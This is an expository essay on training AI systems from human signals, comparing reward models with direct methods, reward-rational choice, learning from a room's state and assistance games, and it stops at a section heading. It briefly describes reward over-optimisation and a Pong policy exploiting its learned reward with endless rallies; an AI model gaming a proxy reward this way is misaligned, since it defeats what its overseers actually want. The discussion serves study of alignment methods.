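# Learning from preferences, demonstrations and context: directly, or through a single learned reward

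## Human signals, learned rewards and the argument for going without

People who build AI systems can rarely write down what they want as a formula, so they train the system on evidence of what people want, such as which of two answers someone preferred, how an expert does the job, or what a user wrote back when the result was bad. The usual method fits a scoring function to this evidence, which gives any behaviour a single number, and then trains the system to score well. A rival family of methods trains the system directly on the evidence, without a score. Proponents of the two approaches disagree about how many resources each one takes and whether the finished system does what people meant.

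A tenant asks an AI assistant whether her lease lets her sublet a room. It does, if the landlord agrees in writing, but the assistant writes five paragraphs, mostly on subletting in general, and gives the answer in the last line. The developer might learn of this fault from a comparison, in which a paid rater sees the long reply beside a short one that opens with the answer, and picks the short one. Or a housing lawyer might demonstrate the task by writing the reply she would have given: "Yes, with your landlord's written consent; see clause 14." Or the tenant might complain that the part she needed was at the bottom, that it should come first, and that she has to tell a friend tonight.

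Converting each of these into a number loses information. The rater's choice becomes the fact that one reply outranks another, and a single choice does not settle whether the reason was the order, the length, the tone or the clause number. The lawyer's reply becomes a text that should score highly, but many scoring rules would put it on top, including rules that favour any reply beginning with "Yes". The complaint loses the most. If it is converted to 0.2 out of 1, the score leaves out the instruction to put the answer first and the fact that the deadline was hers alone and has no bearing on the next tenant. A complaint about a wrong clause number could get the same 0.2.

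A *policy* is the rule by which a system chooses its actions or words. For a chat assistant, the policy is the language model itself, a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible reply. A *reward function* gives each action, outcome or response a number, with higher numbers meaning better. Engineers can write one by hand, as they do for simulated walking robots that earn points for staying up and moving forward. Where the goal is too vague for that, they train a second neural network, the *reward model*, on human signals to act as the reward function. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort reward models by whether they learn from demonstrations, goals or preferences.

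An *implicit signal* is evidence of what people want that does not arrive as a numerical reward, such as a comparison, a demonstration, a complaint or the state in which somebody left a room. Some researchers use the term more narrowly. The organisers of *Interactive Learning with Implicit Human Feedback*, a 2023 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, had in mind cues such as speech, gestures, facial expressions and eye movements. An *implicit reward* is a reward function derived by algebra from a trained model's probabilities. Training makes some replies more likely than they were in the starting model, and the implicit reward is the function that would have produced that shift. Nobody fits it separately.

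### The two-stage method

The reward model became popular as a way to save people's time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach simulated robots and Atari players tasks that nobody knew how to score by formula, such as a backflip. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error towards a higher reward, can take hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, more than a person can score. So people judged less than 1% of what the system did. They watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one, declared a tie or declined to compare. A neural network learned to predict these choices and scored the rest.

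The step from choices to scores rests on the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It is the assumption that the chance of preferring one item to another is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards. For a language model, with a prompt $x$, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, it reads:

$$\Pr(\text{a rater picks } y_w) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

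Here $r$ is the reward, $\Delta$ is the gap between the two replies' rewards, and the logistic function $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ converts any gap into a number between 0 and 1. If the short reply about the lease scores 1.2 and the long one 0.3, the difference is 0.9, and the predicted chance that a rater picks the short one is 71%. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so only differences matter. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds of a win. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$ over the collected pairs. Under this formula, the chance of a "wrong" choice approaches zero as the gap in reward grows, but people sometimes press the wrong button even in obvious cases,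 so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the method performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to provide. Atari games were harder, and with human feedback the system never got past the first level of Qbert. The team estimated that the separate reward model cut the human input by a factor of roughly a thousand.

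Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's general-purpose language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the signals. They wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors also ranked between four and nine of the model's replies to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to every pair in those rankings. The model then answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the score. Part of this recipe is a *direct method*, meaning one that trains the policy on the signals themselves, because the team trained on the written answers with no reward in between. The team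 used the rankings in a *two-stage method*, which fits a reward model and then trains the policy to score well on it.

Leaving aside one optional term, the policy $\pi$ in the reinforcement-learning stage maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

The expectation is over prompts and the policy's own replies. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, the starting model that training is meant to stay close to, which for InstructGPT was the model trained on the written answers. The average of the logarithm is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalised. If the new policy makes a reply ten times as likely as the reference policy does, the penalty is about 2.3β. A reward model is reliable only on text similar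 to what its raters saw, so Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit *over-optimisation*, in which the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls. The optional term mixes in some of GPT-3's original training on ordinary text, because scores on several public tests of reading and translation had dropped.

Labelers preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But two labelers comparing the same pair of replies agreed only 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four-fifths of the labelers and tested them on the rest, the models predicted the unseen labelers' choices with 70% accuracy, not far below the labelers' own rate of agreement. They also wrote that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers,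 rather than to any broader notion of human values.

### Post-training in late 2026

Developers call this whole phase post-training because it comes after the model has learned to predict text, and little of the InstructGPT recipe remains unchanged. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture from December, lists three methods in current use: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, fine-tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the answer. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* gives two examples: the sum of all primes below 20, where the reward is 1 if the model answers 77, and a Fibonacci function that must return 55 for its tenth number. Developers still use learned rewards for questions with no definitive answer, such as how well a reply explains opportunity cost, though in practice they mix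 both kinds. With verifiable rewards, they often drop the KL penalty too. A viewer of Lambert's course suggested that this is because a checked answer measures the actual goal, while a reward model is only a proxy for it.

The newest element is distillation, in which one model learns to match the output of another. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a conversation from June 2026, traces the version now common among frontier models to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash in January. The developer first trains several specialist teachers, each with its own run of reinforcement learning in a field such as mathematics or code. A single student then writes its own answers (training on a model's own output is called *on-policy*), and at every word the training moves the student's probabilities towards those of the relevant teacher. DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3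 Ultra use more than ten teachers.

Nathan Lambert remarked in that conversation that reward models still exist but are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. This only partly supports the direct camp. Timbers pointed out that direct preference optimisation, the best-known way to train on comparisons without a reward model, has also dropped out of most leading recipes, and that preferences now enter somewhere in the reward. The distilled student is trained without a reward of its own, but it learns from teachers that were trained with one. Practice at the frontier is also weak evidence about faithfulness, because so much of it concerns mathematics, code and agent tasks, where a program can often determine whether an attempt succeeded.

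### Two claims against the single reward

Critics of the learned reward tend to treat two claims as one. The *efficiency* claim is that learning a reward first wastes data, computation or human effort. The *faithfulness* claim is that this step distorts what people meant, including their reasons, circumstances and disagreements, so that the trained behaviour no longer reflects it. A method can be efficient without being faithful, and vice versa.

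Using a learned reward model adds overhead to training. InstructGPT needed a separate reward model with six billion parameters, a training stage to fit it, and then reinforcement learning. A larger reward model, with 175 billion parameters, proved unstable to train. This overhead matters more than it used to. A chart by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reproduced by Lambert, puts post-training and reinforcement learning at 55% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing by the end of 2026, up from 5% in early 2024.

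Comparisons also carry little information, at most one bit each. A full ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs, but it carries at most about 18 bits because nine items have only 362,880 possible orders. A reward model fitted to such data cannot contain more information about people's wishes than the data did. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the policy may then receive only one number for an entire answer. *STRIDE* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, points out that two chains of reasoning with quite different logical errors can receive the same score, which does not show where the mistake is or why it is one. A table in Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* lists the signal as sparse in reinforcement learning and dense in both supervised training and distillation.

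This is a decent argument, but it leaves out the cost of human labelling, which the reward model kept down in 2017. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day's training on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing, and that 5,000 human comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. If people had judged every attempt, wages would have far exceeded all other costs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that once the labelled attempts have trained the reward model, the policy can go on practising on any number of unlabelled ones. Developers can also fit a reward model with ordinary supervised learning and test it on its own before any policy depends on it, the survey adds. A reward model therefore uses more computation but less human judgement, and whether that is worthwhile depends on which is scarcer.

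Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, state the faithfulness claim with an example of two critiques that may both become a reward of 0.8. One calls a response redundant but correct, and the other calls a response compact but full of typos. They also ask what number anyone should give to "I'm not sure, maybe try again?" They note that scores from different tasks do not share a scale, because praise is much easier to earn on a simple sum than on a hard piece of code.

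If the two responses really are equally good, giving both 0.8 is correct, but the scores don't show how to improve either one. A reward model is fitted to thousands of judgements, so it can recover part of what any single judgement leaves out. One rater's preference for the short reply about the lease could reflect its length or where it puts the answer. Comparing enough pairs, including some long replies with the answer first and some short ones with the answer last, may well show which mattered.

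Disagreement among raters is harder to recover. If 70% of raters pick reply A over reply B, every rater might lean slightly towards A, or 70% might firmly want A and 30% firmly want B. The Bradley-Terry model assigns the same difference in reward, about 0.85, in both cases. In *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training, Lambert traces the problem to the underlying theory of utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if they meet a few conditions, such as not being circular. In Lambert's view, essentially none of these conditions hold for the data that developers collect, because preferences drift during labelling, shift with the framing of the question, and mix helpfulness, honesty, tone and length with the annotator's habits. That seems a little strong for easy comparisons, where most raters would choose the same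 way tomorrow, but it is fair for contested ones.

Training can also exploit a proxy. Christiano and colleagues saw this happen when they collected all their comparisons at the start. The reward model captured only part of what mattered in Pong, and the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, which produced endless rallies. Collecting new comparisons throughout training prevented this.

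Some of these losses occur before any reward model exists. When a rater clicks on the shorter reply, the click doesn't record why, so a method trained directly on it lacks the reason too. Removing the reward model can eliminate a training stage and a source of error, but it can't recover information that was never collected. The developer has to collect a richer signal, such as the rater's complaint, and have a way to train on it.

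Luo and colleagues collected a model's responses with written feedback on each, then trained the model to produce each response when given the instruction and the feedback that response had received. They did not have to sort the feedback into good and bad. To use the model, one puts the desired feedback before the instruction, for instance that the code is correct, efficient and compact, and the model produces the kind of response that tends to receive it. In pilot experiments, this matched or beat strong methods that rely on scores. When the desired feedback is praise, the ideal policy under this scheme is the one that maximises a reward minus a KL penalty, where the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the response would receive that praise. The method therefore still has an implicit reward, but it removes the separate step of choosing and fitting one and the need to reduce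 each critique to a number.

### The case for a reward, and Christiano's reply

The classical defence of rewards comes from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who in 2000 set out *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from observed behaviour to the reward function that would explain it. They wanted the reward function because it is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

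For a robot delivering a parcel in a building with a hundred rooms, a policy has to specify a move for every room, while a reward function only has to specify the room where the parcel belongs. If the owner walls up a corridor, some of the policy's moves will be blocked, but the reward function will still be correct, and the robot can use it to plan a new route. A robot that had only copied the moves would have to start again. Learning the reward should also need less data, because there is less to learn.

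Recovering the reward is difficult because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour, and many less trivial functions fit equally well. Ng and Russell chose among them by preferring rewards that are small and mostly zero, and that clearly separate the best action from the next best. These preferences are sensible, but they come from the researchers, not the person they observed. Ng and Russell also called the reward "transferable", but they were describing the true reward, and a developer has only an estimate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of behaviour, a reward learned in one environment is not guaranteed to lead to the right behaviour in another, even when the two differ only slightly in how actions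 lead to results. A learned reward may still transfer well in a given case.

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, gave a different defence of learning policies directly in *Learn policies or goals?*, an essay on Arbital from his blog on AI control. He had proposed training a system to take whatever action its overseer would most approve of, without trying to give it a goal. Colleagues objected much as Ng and Russell would have. They argued that goals are simpler than policies, that data about the world and about what people want is plentiful while verdicts on single decisions are hard to get, and that a system guided by its overseer's approval can never decide better than the overseer.

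Christiano asks the reader to imagine having to earn the approval of aliens. A sensible plan would be to watch them, infer what they value, and help them get it. A learner trained on approval could follow the same plan, so over the long run a capable one should earn at least as much approval as a learner built only to infer goals. It needs little extra data, because a few verdicts are enough to confirm that the overseer likes actions that lead to the outcomes people seem to want, and the learner can pick up the rest from ordinary observation. For decisions the overseer cannot judge alone, he suggests that the overseer consult another approval-trained system, so that a person and a machine assess each action together.

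The indirection is useful because it keeps the inferred goal a tool. Suppose the assistant has concluded from many complaints that tenants want short answers, and a tenant asks about an eviction notice where a short answer would leave out a deadline. A system built to maximise the inferred goal gives the short answer, while one trained for approval can recognise that the inferred goal is only an approximation and depart from it, because it predicts that the tenant would object to the short answer.

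The argument has no experimental support, and it assumes a learner good enough to discover goal inference on its own, or at least to use it when given the algorithm. A small model with a few thousand approvals to learn from may never manage either, and then the succinctness of a reward is useful. The argument also supports learning directly less than it first appears to, because approval is still a verdict on actions, and a developer could train a network to predict it and use the prediction as a score. Christiano rejects treating an inferred goal as the definitive account of what people want, and a developer can make that mistake with or without a reward model.

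## Reward-rational choice: one reward inferred from every kind of signal

Christiano wanted an inferred goal to remain a tool that a system could set aside when its overseer would object. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the inferred goal a much larger role. It treats whatever a person does around a robot as evidence about one reward function, which the robot then acts on. This is the strongest proposal for a single reward, because people don't have to express everything as comparisons or scores. The robot can combine what it learns when a person pushes its arm aside, hits its off switch, or leaves their shoes lined up by the door.

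### How a signal becomes a choice

Jeon and colleagues interpret each signal as a choice, even if the person never thought of it as one. The designer lists the options the person could have chosen (the choice set) and supplies a *grounding*, which maps each option to behaviour. The grounding is necessary because a reward function scores behaviour, not sentences or button presses.

| Signal | Choice set | Grounding |
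|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips on show | The behaviour in each clip |
| Demonstration | Every course of action the person could have shown | That course of action |
| Correction, such as a push on a robot arm | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switching off | Pressing the switch or leaving it alone | Staying put from that moment, or carrying on as planned |
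| Initial state of the world | Every state the place could have been in | All the histories of human action that end in that state, weighted equally |

The person then picks option $c$ from the choice set $\mathcal{C}$ with probability

$$\Pr(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

Here $\psi$ is the grounding, and $\beta$ measures how reliably people pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option. (This β is unrelated to the one that sets the KL penalty.) When an option stands for several possible behaviours, the formula uses their average reward. With only two options, it is the Bradley-Terry model with the rewards multiplied by β. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by imagining a person who settles for good enough, and so falls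 short of the best available reward by a fixed amount on average. The formula gives the probability distribution that fits this description while assuming as little else as possible about the person.

Suppose a robot sees someone walk round a rug in the hall instead of across it. If the person is indifferent to the rug, the short path is worth 10 to them and the detour 8. If they dislike walking on it, the short path is worth only 4 and the detour is still worth 8. With β = 0.5, an indifferent person takes the detour with probability 0.27, and a person who dislikes walking on the rug takes it with probability 0.88. If the robot starts with even odds, it should now assign a probability of 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or about 0.77, to the person disliking it. A second detour raises this to about 0.91.

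Other kinds of signal update the same belief. Suppose the robot now heads across the rug itself and the person switches it off, and that a stationary robot is worth 5 to them whether or not they mind the rug. An indifferent person would press the switch with probability 0.08 and a rug-averse one with probability 0.62, so the robot's belief that the person is rug-averse rises to about 0.99. The calculation multiplies the probabilities of the signals, which assumes that the signals are independent given the reward. Each kind of signal can have its own β.

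A robot can also avoid some crude misreadings by considering the options a person passed over. If told not to go into the water, it could obey by never moving, but it can infer that someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so. Jeon and colleagues treat punishment similarly. Studies have found that people reward and punish a robot based on how it did compared with what they expected, so a score of −1 should count as a preference for the expected behaviour, not as a literal quantity of reward.

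This partly answers the critics who object to turning a complaint into a score of 0.2 out of 1. It doesn't help much with the tenant who wanted the answer first and had to tell a friend that night. Someone still has to provide a grounding that links her words to the replies she would accept and separates her lasting request from her deadline. The formalism uses such a grounding but includes no method for producing one.

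The choice of which kind of feedback to give is also informative. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot near lava, with a person who could either push it onto another path or switch it off. When every available push would have sent the robot through lava, the person tended to switch it off. A robot that considered why the person hadn't pushed it became more confident that lava was bad. But when the simulated person chose between the push and the switch at random, a robot that treated the choice as informative did badly.

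### Learning from the state of a room

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea that a room can be a signal. In its example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the middle of the room. The vase is still intact after Alice has been walking around it for some time. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot should infer that she took care to avoid it, and avoid it too.

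Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of hand-written features, such as the number of broken vases. For any given weights, it calculates how a noisily rational Alice would have acted from some earlier moment. It then adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end with the room as the robot found it, and adjusts the weights to make this total as high as possible. The algorithm must be given a model of how the world works in advance, because otherwise it can't separate the effects of Alice's actions from what would have happened anyway.

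A robot that maximised only this inferred reward would probably stand still, since the room is supposedly already how Alice wants it. Shah and colleagues therefore added the inferred reward to an incomplete instruction and tested the combination in five small simulated worlds. They compared it with following the instruction alone and with two methods that penalise side effects. One penalises any change to the features, and the other penalises changes that make some states of the world unreachable.

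All three careful methods spared the vase. In a room with a moving toy train, the method that penalises any change immediately broke the train to stop its position from changing. The other two left it alone. In an orchard, the robot had no instruction, but a basket that had started out empty held two apples. Only the robot that simulated the past picked apples. In another test, the train needed a fresh battery to keep running, and one of the two spare batteries was already gone. When the instruction mentioned only the door, only the simulating robot kept the train going. It also inferred that Alice didn't want batteries lying around, because this explained the missing battery almost as well as her wanting the train to run.

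In the fifth world, the vase was far from any sensible route for Alice, so its survival was no evidence of her wishes. The robot's own route led over the vase, and the robot broke it. Both penalty methods avoided the vase. The robot's inference was sound given what it knew, though the algorithm does include histories with broken vases when it is unsure where Alice started. A human visitor would have spared the vase anyway, because people have learned elsewhere that vases shouldn't be broken.

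Adding up every possible history is feasible only in tiny worlds. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, instead trained networks to guess the previous action and state, and ran them backwards from the observed state to sample plausible pasts. They then ran the current policy forwards from the start of those pasts, and increased the reward for features that were more common in the backward runs than in the forward ones. A single snapshot was sometimes enough to reproduce a skill, such as a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, although the snapshot included the speed of every joint as well as its position.

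They had to learn the features separately, from general experience of the simulator, because an unconstrained network fitted to one snapshot could give a reward of 1 to that exact state and 0 to everything else. They also point out that Bob's room may be messy because he is too busy to clean it, in which case the mess is poor evidence of how clean he would like it.

The last row of the table also seems to fit the framework awkwardly, as Bob's room shows. In the original algorithm, people choose actions and the room is the result. Jeon and colleagues instead treat the room itself as the choice, and average the reward over the histories that lead to it. The two versions give different probabilities, because the original makes a mess more likely if it can come about in many careless ways, while the averaging ignores how many ways there are. The original seems more believable, since Bob never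 chose this mess from a set of possible rooms.

### Combining signals in practice

Demonstrations are difficult to handle as choices because the formula's denominator sums over everything the person could have shown, which nobody can list for a walking robot. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) avoids this problem by using only behaviour the system has already observed. Its algorithm, LEOPARD, ranks a good demonstration above everything the robot has tried, and ranks the robot's attempts above any demonstration of what not to do. It then treats each item as chosen from a set containing that item and everything ranked below it. This makes the calculation manageable, but it assumes that the robot never does better than its teacher. The paper also gives no ranking for corrections, spoken instructions or the state of a room, so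 its version covers fewer signals than the original.

LEOPARD was tested on four simulated tasks, with 16 runs of each, and compared with two other methods. One was the standard sequence of fitting a reward to demonstrations and then refining it with comparisons, and the other combined comparisons with a form of imitation. When half the feedback was comparisons and half was good demonstrations, LEOPARD scored 5,650 on Half Cheetah, a running task, against 1,540 for the better of the other two. On Ant, which has a four-legged body, it scored 2,630 against 150. All of these methods learn a reward of some sort, so the results don't show whether a system needs one.

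It is less clear that mixing signals helped. Brown and colleagues shared out a roughly fixed amount of feedback between the kinds in each mixture, so a new kind of signal displaced some of another:

| Feedback given to LEOPARD | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
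| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Good and bad demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

Using good demonstrations alone gave the best results on two of the four tasks. The mixture's lead on Half Cheetah is within the noise, since the standard errors there are several hundred points. With demonstrations alone, an older method of inferring rewards also averaged higher than LEOPARD on Cliff Walking (849 to 580).

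Anyone who mixes signals also has to decide how much weight to give a demonstration relative to a comparison. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, avoid setting such weights by hand by writing a probability formula for each of four kinds of feedback (comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops) and fitting one reward network to all of them at once. In their formula for stops, the chance of a stop at each moment grows with how far the robot has fallen short of the best actions so far, with older mistakes counting for less. This replaces the simple choice between pressing the switch and leaving it alone. The network gives a mean and a variance for each reward, so a developer can see where the feedback leaves the reward uncertain.

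Baur and colleagues scaled the scores so that 0 is a random policy and 100 is one trained on the true reward. With all four kinds of feedback, MAVRL scored at least 95 on three grid puzzles. It scored 93.5 on Lunar Lander, where demonstrations alone reached 115.7. Fitting all the feedback jointly worked better than training separate reward models and averaging them, which scored 54.9 on a grid where the joint method scored 100. But in this test, each extra kind of feedback also added data. When Baur and colleagues held the total amount of data fixed, using a single informative kind often beat a mixture on the grids, while mixtures were generally competitive on the control tasks.

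The experiments also included a direct method, a policy trained to imitate the demonstrations. After training, the environment was changed, for instance by strengthening the gravity and wind in Lunar Lander. The imitator's performance dropped sharply. Policies retrained on the learned reward did much better, especially when that reward came from demonstrations or from all four signals. This supports Ng and Russell's claim that a reward transfers to new conditions. The retrained policies were able to practise in those conditions, which takes more computing. The imitator could not do the same because it had no reward to train on.

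To work out which signals a developer should collect, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, imagine a teacher who knows the true reward and picks the feedback that identifies it fastest. The reward is again a weighted sum of features, and each piece of feedback rules out the weights that are inconsistent with it. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the least ambiguity, because a single demonstration ranks one route above every alternative from the same starting point. With unlimited feedback, comparisons rule out more weights than demonstrations do, since they can also rank two mediocre routes or two routes with different starting points. Jeon and colleagues had found a similar pattern in simulation, where demonstrations were most useful early on and comparisons were better for fine-tuning.

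Larian and colleagues also proved that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. If every route through a hall crosses exactly two squares of rug, you can't tell from a person's route what they think of rugs. This is one reason a reward learned in one place may fail in another. Their algorithm therefore selects a few environments that complement each other before it selects the feedback. They generated 50 layouts of each of two grid tasks and kept ten back for testing. On the unseen layouts, the learned reward led to perfect behaviour in the simpler task and nearly perfect behaviour in the other, which had lava to avoid. Feedback chosen at random gave worse results with the same number of queries. But the teacher in these experiments never makes a mistake and already knows the reward as a list of numbers, which a person could give to the system directly instead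 of teaching it through feedback.

### When the model of people is wrong

In all three projects, a program generated the feedback from the true reward, mostly with the same kind of formula the learner assumed. The experiments therefore show how well the inference works if people choose roughly as the formula describes, but not whether they do.

In the rug example, the robot can draw the wrong conclusion if it is mistaken about which options the person had. Suppose a chair was blocking the short path and the robot hadn't noticed. The detour was the person's only option, so it is no evidence that they dislike the rug, and the robot should have stayed at even odds. The error grows with more data, and after ten such detours the robot's odds that the person dislikes the rug are about 140,000 to 1. A learner can also be wrong about the reason for a choice. For example, it may assume that raters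 judge a clip by the reward it collects when they judge it by how far it falls short of the best possible play.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) splits behaviour into a reward function and a planner, the procedure, biases included, by which a person turns what they want into action. It proves more generally that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The person who avoids the rug may dislike it, or may love walking on rugs and reliably do the opposite of what they want. If β were −0.5, meaning the person tends to pick the worse option, the first detour would have lowered the robot's estimated probability that the person dislikes the rug from 0.5 to 0.14.

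Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the perverse ones either, because several absurd explanations are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. For example, the person could be perfectly rational and want only to do exactly what they did, or they could want nothing and act by a fixed rule. A sensible account of someone's values and biases contains more information than their behaviour does, so it is probably more complex than these. We therefore need assumptions about what people value or how they err, in addition to observations of their behaviour.

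That is a serious result, but people make such assumptions all the time. When they see a man snatch his hand from a hot stove, they assume he disliked the heat. Setting β above zero is one such assumption, and it excludes the perverse planner. The practical question is how wrong the assumptions can be before the inferred reward is useless.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied what happens when the learner's model of a person is wrong. Suppose the learner uses the exponential formula for the person's actions and has unlimited observations of them. If the person takes the best actions most often in every situation, the learner still recovers a reward with the right optimal behaviour, even if the exact probabilities are quite different from the formula's. A wrong positive value of β is also harmless, because it only rescales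 the reward. But none of the standard models they examined tolerates an error about how much the person discounts the future or how actions lead to results. In a 2024 sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they measured the size of the errors and found that very mild misspecification can make the inferred reward badly wrong.

The reassuring result about β also depends on having unlimited data of one kind. When the learner sees two detours and a press of the off switch, β determines how much each counts, and a wrong value can let the least reliable signal dominate. In tests by Baur and colleagues, the learner assumed a nearly rational demonstrator when the demonstrator was acting almost at random. On one grid, a reward learned from demonstrations alone fell from 95 to about 10.

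Adding other signals helped, up to a point. On the two grids reported in most detail, the full mixture kept at least 90% of its score when the comparisons, ratings or stops were unreliable, but only 38% and 50% when the demonstrations were unreliable. Most of these errors were random noise, which other signals can partly correct. A bias that affected everything a person did, such as a habit of putting off unpleasant tasks, would be harder to detect.

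Defenders of learned rewards can reply that every method needs some model of people. Copying a demonstration assumes that the demonstrator acted well, and training directly on comparisons assumes that raters pick what they want. Reward-rational choice at least requires the designer to write the assumptions down. Someone who learns about the chair can delete the short path from the choice set, and the robot's belief returns to 0.5. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that, under their approach, a robot with a wrong model of people may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

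The reply is correct, but it leaves out how far a mistake can spread. A robot that only copied the detours would keep walking round that rug after the chair had gone, wasting a few seconds a day, whereas a robot that has inferred a dislike of rugs may apply it in every room and perhaps refuse to vacuum them. A learned reward carries over to new situations, as it did in the Lunar Lander test, and its errors carry over with it. A robot can limit the damage by considering several candidate rewards instead of settling on one. That would make it cautious after a single detour, with its belief at 0.77, but after ten detours round a chair it hadn't noticed, it would be almost certain of the wrong reward and no longer cautious.

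## Assistance games: acting while the reward stays uncertain

A robot that considers several candidate rewards needs a way to act before it knows which one is right. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provided one by treating the person and the robot as two players who share a reward that only the person knows. Researchers now usually call this an *assistance game*. It still uses a reward, but the robot never has to commit to a single estimate of it.

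Throughout, the robot's objective is to maximise the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be, and not to adopt as its own the reward that the person's behaviour suggests. Someone's morning routine may reveal a strong desire for coffee, but, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, the robot should not come to want coffee itself.

### The game, and why people should teach

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state and a reward parameter θ, from a distribution that both players know. θ can be anything that pins down the goal, such as a weight for each of several features or the blueprint of a house. At each step both players see the state $s$ and act, and the reward depends on the state, both actions and θ. The best pair of policies maximises

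$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

where $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the human's and the robot's actions, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The human's policy can use θ, but the robot's can use only what it has seen. After each human action, the robot updates its belief $b$ about θ:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$$

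This is the same calculation as in the rug example, except that the robot now also acts, and its actions affect what it observes next. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can play optimally using only the current state and this belief, without storing the whole history.

The human has a reason to teach the robot. In the paper's example, a person values paperclips at θ each and staples at 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each on its own. At θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would conclude that the person prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, those two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the optimal solution,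 the person makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55.

A user who understands the robot will deliberately give demonstrations that don't show the best way to do the task, which is a problem for any method that assumes they do. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn rewards, the robot did better when the demonstrator chose an instructive route than when the demonstrator collected as much reward as possible.

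Staying uncertain about the reward changes what the robot does only while more evidence can still arrive. In the same example, once the person has left and the robot will learn nothing more, its best policy is to maximise a single reward, the one at the average of its beliefs about θ. At that point, the assistance game no longer differs much from the two-stage method.

### Learning and acting in one problem

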